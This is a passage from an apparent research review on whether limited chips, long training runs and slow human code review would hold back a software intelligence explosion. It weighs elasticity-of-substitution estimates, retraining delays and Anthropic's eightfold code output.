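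Another commenter argued that the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest models, rather than computing in general. Total computing has grown enormously, but the largest models have grown with it, so companies can still run only a few such experiments. Many ideas help small models but fail on large ones. The commenter doubted that any number of tests on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would have led to today's reasoning models.

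Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model. It might use a thousandth of the training compute so that it could run many experiments at nearly full size. He estimated that this reduction in compute was equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter thought this plausible. A company that could progress a hundred times faster with models a tenth as expensive to train would have good reason to build those instead.

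## Is computing power for experiments the main limit?

Greenblatt and Lifland gave their three imaginary companies the same supply of chips, and the argument was about how much more a better workforce could achieve with it. Many people expect that it couldn't achieve much more. Researchers have to test a new training method to find out whether it works, and every test uses chips. Clever researchers can waste fewer tests, but once they waste almost none, adding more researchers helps little. Ideas also get harder to find as research uses up the easy ones, so each improvement needs more tests than the last. With a fixed number of chips, progress would then slow down however many AI researchers a company had.

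If this is right, it rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, treats this as the best objection to the idea and tries to answer it.

### How high the ceiling is

Davidson quantifies the objection with the CES function, giving research labor and chips equal weights and keeping the supply of chips fixed. When ρ is negative, labor's term in the formula shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so the result approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(1/|ρ|). The last column of the table gives this ceiling, and the columns before it give the formula's results for smaller increases in labor.

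| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

With ten times the labor, the speedup is 2.4 if ρ is −0.4 and 3.0 if ρ is −0.1. These values are so close that we can hardly tell from today's measurements of AI's effect on research whether the ceiling is 6, as the first ρ implies, or 1,000, as the second does.

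Davidson defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new chips. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that this efficiency triples every year, and at that rate a 100,000-fold gain takes about ten and a half years. To achieve it in one year, research would have to run, on average, more than ten times faster than now. If ρ is −0.4, research cannot run that fast. If ρ is −0.2, a company would need about 1,000 times today's labor just to reach the required pace, and more to keep it up as ideas got harder to find. The required speedup is smaller if algorithms are already improving faster than threefold a year. It is only fivefold at the highest rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, which is tenfold a year.

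### A number from American factories

The value of −0.4 comes from a post by Epoch AI that Davidson quotes. Epoch AI based it on a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI offered this as an example and said it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Other estimates from the wider economy put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would mean ceilings between about 2 and 100.

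Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these figures to AI research. A washing machine manufacturer can't do anything like running a smaller experiment, and it has much less to gain from optimizing every part of its process. The economists' data also typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Extrapolating that far is a good reason to distrust −0.4, but the formula could be wrong in either direction, so this is no evidence that the true value is closer to zero.

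Economists also usually count workers without asking whether they have become smarter or faster. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, the median guess was that progress would go six times faster if everyone at a company became as good as its best employee. If respondents assumed the company's chips stayed the same, this modest change would already reach the ceiling for a ρ of −0.4. The guess is uncertain, though, and Kokotajlo and Lifland used a factor of only 2.5 for a similar step in their own forecast.

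Substitution may also become easier over time. Over decades, economies behave roughly as if ρ were 0. This may be because people invent new ways of producing things that suit whatever has become plentiful, as Charles Jones proposed in 2003. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very fast could reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of decades. Some of that reorganization would need only thought, such as planning how to stop hopeless experiments early. But a company would also have to run experiments to check whether the new methods gave reliable results, and those would take chips and time.

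Davidson's broadest argument is that AI can improve in several ways, and progress can continue as long as one of them remains possible. Researchers might learn more from small experiments, build better software around existing models, or have models generate their own training data. The objection succeeds only if a shortage of chips blocks every way of improving AI. This is a fair criticism of the CES formula, which treats research as a single process that needs both labor and chips. However, some kinds of improvement can yield only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel now achieves half of the highest possible efficiency, even the best researchers can only double it. AI could make rapid progress through such improvements and then run out of things to improve.

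Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply ceilings on the speedup that seem too low. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labor, he finds a maximum speedup below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. His range for ρ therefore rests on a judgment about the ceiling and can't serve as independent evidence for it. He acknowledges this when he suggests that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling. He puts the chance of an explosion despite limited chips at 10 to 40 percent.

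He also concludes that the exact value of ρ within his range makes little difference early on, while labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. That is true near 10 times, but by 1,000 times the speedup is 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if it is 0. A decade of research would then take a year at the lower speedup and under four months at the higher one.

### Chips for thinking and chips for testing

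The table leaves out the computing power that extra labor would use. AI researchers run on chips too, and when the supply is fixed, a chip that is running a researcher can't also run an experiment. Davidson mentions the extreme case of AIs that work through a neural network's arithmetic by reasoning alone, so that thinking replaces experiments. He offers this case only to show that the formula must fail somewhere. In practice, such reasoning would use far more computing power than the experiment it replaced.

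Still, a company may not need many of its chips to run AI researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. On one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens to do work that would take a person up to a working day. That implies a workforce of 20 million, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction and assumes that expert-level AI researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Even a tenth of that workforce would be hundreds of times larger than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ.

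In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Without knowing the starting share, outsiders can't tell how much computing this took from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for any company's spending on AI labor, but guess that it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

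More is known about how companies divide their chips between experiments and the final training of their products. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments, broadly defined to include any training that did not directly shape a released model. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

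A 90–10 split means that OpenAI's experiments used enough computing to repeat all of its final runs nine times, or to run 900 experiments at 1 percent of their combined size. But the news outlet *The Information* reported that OpenAI spent only a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, which would pay for just 33 such experiments. Estimates of how scarce large experiments were at OpenAI that year therefore start from figures that differ by a factor of 27, probably because research and training were defined differently. An abandoned training run, for example, could count as either.

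### How small can a useful experiment be?

Davidson points out that research needs experiments, and chips are only a means to run them. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Software progress would then increase both labor and experiments, so no essential input to research would stay fixed.

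A skeptic can reply, like the commenter on SlowCorp, that what counts is the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write this number as

near-frontier experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute

Here *x* measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size reliably predicts what will happen at full size, *x* is 1,000. Better algorithms make each chip more useful for experiments and for the final run by the same amount, so the two effects cancel out. Chan and colleagues make the same point.

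A company with a fixed stock of chips has two ways to get more of these experiments. It can shrink its final run, as Greenblatt suggested for AutomatedCorp, or it can raise *x* by learning more from small models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on the second option mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve their methods. But small experiments may reveal less as the gap in size between them and the largest models grows.

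Davidson also answers with evidence from the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. Progress did not slow down, as it would have if it had depended on those experiments.

This is a strong argument against the most extreme version of the objection, in which labor is useless without more large experiments. It is weaker against milder versions, because the number of researchers grew quickly during the same years and may have made up for some of the loss. The world's total is also a poor guide to any one company's situation, since the leading companies may have gained a larger share of the chips. The largest runs also kept growing, and if bigger models themselves made algorithms look better, the steady progress of the past decade does not show what would happen once the supply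 of chips stopped growing.

### Gains that depend on scale

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They found that changes in algorithms had a negligible effect on how much models benefit from additional computing.

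Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gains by experiment and reached a different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without well-known innovations. The innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold in total, and the total was still below 100-fold after they added generous estimates for others.

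They then trained models of several sizes. Most innovations helped by about the same factor at every size. The exception was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the switch to early Transformers alone had made training 352 times more efficient.

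In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. This improvement also depended on scale, and it brought a further gain of 3.7 times. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times, and these two improvements made up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

This kind of progress can appear to continue after people have stopped inventing new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate it with a series of Transformers that share one later improvement and have ever larger compute budgets. Their algorithms get about 63 percent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but stay exactly twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. The 63 percent annual gain would disappear if budgets stopped growing. Some of the steady progress in Davidson's historical argument may be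 of this kind. Davidson acknowledged that researchers may have been finding the easy gains at each new scale of hardware, which they could not do if the scale stayed fixed.

In the same period, small experiments revealed the biggest improvement, but they also led companies to spend their training budgets less efficiently until someone ran larger experiments. The Transformer was already far better than the LSTM in tiny models, so a researcher with few chips would have chosen it, though without knowing how large its advantage would become. The earlier rule for dividing a training budget, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, was wrong partly because they derived it from models that were too small. It worked about as well as the later rule within the range they tested and got worse beyond it.

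Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms could even make small models worse but large ones better, so researchers who relied on small tests would discard them. They conclude that a limit on computing would make improvements harder to discover as well as harder to use. Their own largest models had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the figure of 352 applies to computing budgets many thousands of times larger than theirs. Their evidence that small experiments can mislead therefore comes from small experiments, extrapolated a very long way. They also left out reasoning models and other developments since 2023.

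Even if they are right, a company with a fixed supply of chips could make larger gains than they saw in tiny models. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, if progress depends on scale, the same innovation can bring a larger gain to a company with a larger budget. A leading company whose supply of chips stopped growing would still have an enormous number of them. It could keep looking for designs that work well at that scale, but it could no longer get more out of its existing designs by adding chips.

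### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest combination of staff and chips for the research they want to do. If computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a company will then use more of it per employee, and how much more depends on σ:

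ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

For example, suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. If σ is 0, companies keep the same amount of computing per employee. If σ is 1, they double it, and the shares of spending on staff and computing stay the same. If σ is above 1, they more than double it, and a larger share of their spending goes to computing.

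Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation and then a version that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing.

| What labor is combined with | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Standard error allowing for poor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

A σ of 2.58 means that labor can easily replace computing, so there would be no ceiling. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more large experiments.

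In both estimates, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. The price of a computing operation fell steeply compared with wages during these years. If companies were buying operations, they responded to the lower price by buying so many more that their total spending on them rose, as buyers do when computing is a good substitute for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies were buying experiments, they kept paying for something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't replace it. The data don't show which of the two they were buying.

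Whitfill and Wu acknowledge weaknesses in their data. They pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and their staff numbers include people who do no research. Their only source for how much computing went to research was the report in *The Information*, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. The estimates of σ would not change if the true fraction was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time, especially the estimate for near-frontier experiments. The assumption implies that each company's number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs in the calculation.

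They also repeated the analysis in several ways and report qualitatively similar results. That holds for near-frontier experiments, where every estimate was close to zero or below it. The estimate for computing power was less stable. It fell to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. A σ of 0.89 would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. In Davidson's setup, it would mean a ceiling of about 300, which hardly matters for the next few years.

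No better estimate has replaced these. A September 2026 review by Cunningham and colleagues listed this study as the only one of σ in AI research and called its findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote that review.

### Limited chips without a ceiling

Even if σ is 1 and labor faces no ceiling, a fixed supply of chips could prevent an explosion. Whether it does depends on what economists call the returns to research, *r*. If research effort grows by 1 percent a year, software efficiency grows by *r* percent a year in the long run. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. Progress then speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

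*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and one interval runs from 0.4 to 2.7. These estimates treat labor as the only input. The paper then adds computing in a Cobb-Douglas function, with a weight of about two-thirds. Because this leaves labor with a weight of about one-third, doubling the number of researchers alone raises research effort by only about 26 percent. The effective returns fall by a factor of about three, to below 1.

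This conflicts with Davidson's view that, without a hard ceiling, returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion. Giving labor and chips equal weights, as he does, would not remove the conflict, since half of 1.9 is still less than 1. Defending his view requires either a higher estimate of *r* or his argument that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that argument is right, labor and experiments both grow as software improves, and there is no reason to divide the returns by three. But if only near-frontier experiments matter, the compute they need doesn't fall relative to the final run, and dividing by three is still justified.

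The estimates of *r* may be too high if the number of chips is fixed. They come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and Chan and colleagues point out that this growth may have made possible some of the gains attributed to researchers. But the estimates may also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run.

Computer chess offers better data, although it is further from the subject. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* examines Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record the results. It estimates *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be on either side of 1. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests, so the estimate describes the returns to running more tests. It doesn't show what would happen if many excellent programmers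 joined the project but had to share the same computers.

### An agent with faster chips

One recent experiment seems to point the other way. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents produce 117 computer science papers, from the idea to the finished text, with little guidance. To test whether better hardware would help, they had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, redo the work for eight topics that needed graphics chips, using Nvidia's H100 chips instead of the slower A6000. It wrote three papers per topic on each kind of chip.

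AI reviewers with access to the code and results scored the papers on a ten-point scale. The average was 4.51 with the slower chips and 4.26 with the faster ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was the agent's ability to design experiments, not computing power.

The drop of a quarter of a point between the two sets of 24 papers could easily be chance, because scores vary a lot from paper to paper. When a different automated reviewer scored all of Codex's original papers, the standard deviation was 0.85. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the agent had one H100 or eight. But a large improvement would probably have shown up, and none did.

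Zhang and colleagues' explanation is convincing for this agent. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper on average, and many of its papers were small pilot studies. About four in ten of them tested too little to support a conclusion, for example by using a single small dataset. Faster chips are of little use when an agent plans too few experiments to need them.

The compute objection, however, concerns researchers with far more good ideas than they can test. In this experiment the agent had few ideas and plenty of chips, so the results depended more on the agent than on the chips. The projects were also small academic studies that didn't require experiments on models near the size of the largest ones. The slower chips would have constrained a stronger agent much more if it had planned fifty good experiments per paper.

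## How much delay do training runs and other waits impose?

Even a company with all the chips it could use would have to wait for its models to train. If the large training run takes three months, the new model arrives at least three months after researchers settle its design. A simple formula separates this wait from the research:

time per generation = *T* + *R*/*s*

Here *T* is the waiting time, *R* is how long the research would take without AI, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes the research. Suppose *T* is 3 months and *R* is 9 months, so the company produces one generation of models a year. If *s* is 10, a generation takes 3.9 months. Even if research became instant, a generation would still take 3 months, so the company could never produce more than four a year. This is Amdahl's law with a quarter of the original time not sped up.

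The final run is only part of *T*. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies also generate training data with other models and train some models they never release. Some of this work has to be done in sequence and takes a long time however fast people think. Required safety tests and approvals can also add to *T*.

The formula also assumes that research and training take turns, but researchers usually work on the next model while the current one trains. If the two overlap completely, each generation takes *T* or *R*/*s*, whichever is longer. The company in the example would then produce a generation every nine months at first, and reach its limit of four a year once research went three times faster. With a second cluster of chips, it could pass that limit by starting a new run before the last one ended. But it would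 have to settle the new model's design before the previous model was available to help, so each model would help design the model two generations later.

### Long runs and frequent releases

Outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI spent a similar 90 to 100 days training GPT-4, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI found that training times grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year across 38 leading language models released since 2020. On that trend, runs in late 2026 would take about seven months. Companies seldom publish these figures, so the true length could be far from either estimate.

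New models come out far more often than this. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of 2026 and September 22, or one every 19 days, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) found that the average gap across all the major developers shrank from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026.

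The gap between releases across the industry shrinks when more companies release models, even if no company works faster. A single company can also release models at shorter intervals than its training runs last, by training several at once or by using different post-training to make several products from one large run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. Those gaps of 57 and 60 days are too short for separate three-month runs done one after another. Models are also often announced weeks or months after training ends, according to Epoch AI.

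The interval between large runs would be more informative about *T*. From the labels on a published OpenAI chart, gw infers that five to six months separated GPT-6.2 from Spud, an OpenAI model of about March 2026. If a run took three or four of those months and nothing overlapped, waiting made up between half and four-fifths of the cycle, and instant research would make the cycle at most twice as fast. This is one outsider's inference, but a run of the same length does take up a larger share of the cycle as the rest gets shorter. When leading models came out every one to two years, a three-month run took up only an eighth to a quarter of the cycle.

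A delay can also hold back improvements and then release them all together. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its base models (models before post-training) predict code that they did not see in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the models' error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. AI's help with research might explain the acceleration, but gw suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up its large training runs for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud in similar terms. If this is right, these rates understate the pace of research before 2026 and overstate it afterward.

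### Paying for a shorter run

Companies choose how long to train. A run's training compute is roughly the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run, so halving the length on the same cluster halves the compute. That would normally produce a worse model, but if researchers have meanwhile doubled the efficiency of their algorithms, the shorter run produces an equally good one. The company could instead keep the original length and train a better model, so it has to trade speed against capability. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, using a year's gain entirely for speed would cut a 90-day run to 30 days and leave the model no better.

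Some gains are much larger. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a small AI company, reports that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less computing. On a fixed set of chips, that would cut a 90-day run to less than two days. Magic instead used the gain to build a more capable model, which it trained with ten times more computing for about $4 million. That model outperformed every open base model at predicting text. The largest companies might gain less from Magic's methods, because their own unpublished methods may already be more efficient than those behind open models.

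Even a company that cares only about capability has a reason not to train for too long. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting early gives it more days of computing, while starting late lets it use better algorithms and chips. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *T* that ends on that date provides effective compute in proportion to

*T* × e^(−*gT*)

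The longest worthwhile training run has length *T* = 1/*g*, where *g* is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. This makes *g* equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40 a year, so the longest worthwhile run is 1/1.40 years, or about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own estimate.

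In this formula, faster research shortens the longest worthwhile training run. If AI made algorithms improve at ten times the present rate while chips stayed the same, *g* would be about 11 and the longest worthwhile run would be 33 days. A company that trained for longer would end up with a model built on outdated methods. The ceiling of four generations a year therefore holds only while companies keep training for three months, and a large speedup in research would give them good reason to use shorter runs.

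### Would retraining prevent an explosion?

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines what happens to this wait once AI does all AI research. He starts from an estimate, which ignores training time, that the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or above ten.

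If a company has to retrain its models, doubling the overall pace of progress requires it to both double the speed of its research and halve its training time. Halving training time takes one more doubling of software efficiency, so the pace doubles after every six doublings instead of every five. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20 percent longer. The delay is proportionally larger in scenarios where progress accelerates faster. If one doubling of software were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

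Davidson also built a simple simulation, which showed much longer delays. It begins with an AI that took 100 days to train and doubles software efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times today's rate. The company then uses half its training chips for research and half to keep training the model. The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good in the simulation, though real software would reach some limit before then.

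| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and at least twice as long if it lasts 30 days. The estimate of 20 percent is much lower because it assumes that companies have already been shortening their runs as research sped up, whereas the simulation assumes that research became ten times faster while runs stayed as long as they are now.

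By late 2026, companies had not clearly begun to shorten their runs. Outside estimates of run length are about the same as for GPT-4, and Epoch AI's trend points toward longer runs. So the simulation is the better guide if full automation comes soon. If it comes gradually, companies will have time to adjust, and the delay should be closer to 20 percent. The simulation may be too optimistic, because it assumes the company keeps training an existing model. A company that had to train each model from scratch would lose the benefit of the first 100 days.

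A later paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), includes the extra doubling in a larger model with many uncertain inputs. In that model, the chance that AI compresses at least three years of progress into one is 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without it. Retraining makes so little difference partly because the paper assumes companies can always halve their training time in exchange for one doubling. It also assumes they lengthen their runs again when progress slows, which softens the decline in simulations where progress fades. The result therefore doesn't test whether runs can become short enough.

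### Improvements that skip the large run

Many improvements don't need a new base model. Researchers can write better instructions for an existing model, connect it to new tools, or build software that lets many copies share a job. They can also reduce the hardware each copy needs, for instance by storing the model's parameters with fewer digits, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. Post-training does change the model, but it starts from an existing one.

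Forethought cites an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved a model in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. Gains in separate domains don't multiply together, so these figures don't measure how much such innovations improve a model overall.

Epoch AI's capabilities index is a broader measure that combines many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning during post-training. OpenAI made this progress while, according to gw, it was failing to scale up its large runs. This is good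 evidence that a company can advance for a year or two without a much larger base model. But post-training may not explain all of the acceleration, because Epoch AI dates its start to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

It is less clear how long such progress could continue. Forethought suggests the returns may diminish steeply if the base model stays the same. A company could still use these methods to keep improving its AI researchers during the next large training run, so the wait would delay only the gains that require a new base model.

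### Work that resists splitting

A company with plenty of chips might also try to shorten a training run by spreading it over more of them. Davidson's estimate of a 20 percent delay depends on dividing training well enough. He warns that otherwise retraining could slow an explosion much more.

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of examples, combine their results and adjust the model's parameters. More chips can share this work, but they can't start the next step until the current one ends, and they need time to exchange results. A run of 200,000 steps, each with 24 seconds of calculation and 6 of communication, would take 69 days. Doubling the number of chips would cut the calculation to 12 seconds but leave communication at 6, so the run would take 42 days rather than 35. Adding more chips couldn't shorten the run below 14 days unless communication got faster.

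The company could use larger batches and take fewer steps. This works well up to a certain batch size, beyond which extra examples hardly improve each step, so the run needs almost as many steps as before.

The same arithmetic applies when better algorithms are used to shorten a run. A new method that halves the number of steps also halves the length of the run. If it instead halves the calculation in each step, communication takes as long as before, and the run in the example again takes 42 days. Doubling efficiency may therefore speed up the run by less than Davidson's sixth doubling requires.

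In reinforcement learning, a model writes its answer one piece at a time, each depending on the pieces before it, and an agent working on software must also wait for programs and tests to finish. More chips allow more attempts at once, but don't make a long attempt much shorter. If each attempt takes five hours and training needs 300 rounds, each starting from the results of the last, the rounds take 1,500 hours, or about nine weeks. Developers can save time by training the model on attempts by a slightly older version, but this can make learning less reliable. As developers train agents on longer tasks, post-training could lose some of its speed advantage.

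Researchers working in parallel also duplicate some of each other's work. Forethought assumes that 30 times as many researchers would provide only 7.7 (30^0.6) times as much useful labor. After allowing for limited experiment compute, it estimates that this would make software progress 2.8 times faster, compared with 5.5 times faster if each researcher thought 30 times faster. Speed would keep its advantage over numbers for any exponent below 1.

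### Chips and data centers

The longest waits are for hardware. Gigawatt data centers take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and new kinds of chips take time to reach them. The forum commentator Nesov expects that companies won't have installed most units of one large Nvidia system, announced for 2027, until 2029. Transformer reports that such delays had already helped hold back larger training runs, because companies ran out of chips. A company producing four generations of models a year would produce eight before a data center it ordered at the start was ready. A sudden speedup in research therefore can't add much to the supply of chips while it is happening, though the supply would still grow as companies finished data centers they had already begun. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

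## Do human judgment and review hold the work back?

Training models and building data centers take time for physical reasons. Other parts of the research cycle take time because people have to make decisions, such as which idea to test, whether a result is real, or whether a code change is good enough to accept. AI has sped up much of the work between these decisions, so the decisions may now limit how fast research moves.

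Anthropic expects this to happen with code if people can't review it as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude wrote only a few percent of the code the company merged before the coding tool Claude Code came out in February 2025, but its share had passed 80 percent by May 2026. The amount of code each engineer merged per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores quality.

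### What eight times as much code implies

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding, that AI had not helped with the other half, and that they divide their time to get the most research done. Under these assumptions and a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times as much code implies a researcher uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

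Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much code as before, which is more than they would have had reason to write under a strict bottleneck. If code and other work had to come in fixed proportions (σ = 0), even instant coding would only let researchers spend the whole day on the other work instead of half of it. They would then do twice as much of that work and need only twice as much code.

Kwa repeated the calculation for other values of σ. For each value, the table shows how much faster coding must have become to explain the eightfold output, and how much of their time researchers would now spend coding.

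| σ | Speedup of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | | |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Kwa thinks values of σ below 0.5 look implausible. At 0.3, for example, AI would have to make coding 114 times faster, and Anthropic's researchers would have to spend less than 4 percent of their time on coding.

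The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If σ is low, the extra code is worth little, but producing so much of it implies a very large coding speedup, which frees time for other work. If σ is high, the extra code is worth more, but the implied speedup is smaller. The two effects nearly cancel when output rises by a factor of about e², or 7.4, which is where Kwa's title comes from. The estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when he allowed for the possibility that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

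### Wordy code and code nobody needed

When coding originally took half of the time, an uplift of 2 requires four times as much useful code. Kwa's estimate therefore falls below 2 if more than half of Anthropic's code is padding or has little value.

Some of the extra code is probably padding. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which would reduce the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026. Kwa doubts that padding explains much of this growth, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

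Barely useful code is harder to measure. Kwa's colleagues have used AI for two tasks they would not have done by hand: diagramming how the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Nate Rush, also of METR, suggested in response to a draft that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be nearly worthless. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and an uplift of only 1.6. Anthropic's count also covers anyone who contributed code within the past year, so some of the growth may come from people who build products rather than models.

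These doubts also weaken the case against a strict bottleneck. The limit of twice as much code applies only to code that researchers have a good reason to write. If they write more because it has become easy or enjoyable, they can write eight times as much code while their research only doubles. Kwa acknowledges that people may not divide their time rationally, and his argument against a low σ depends on the assumption that they do.

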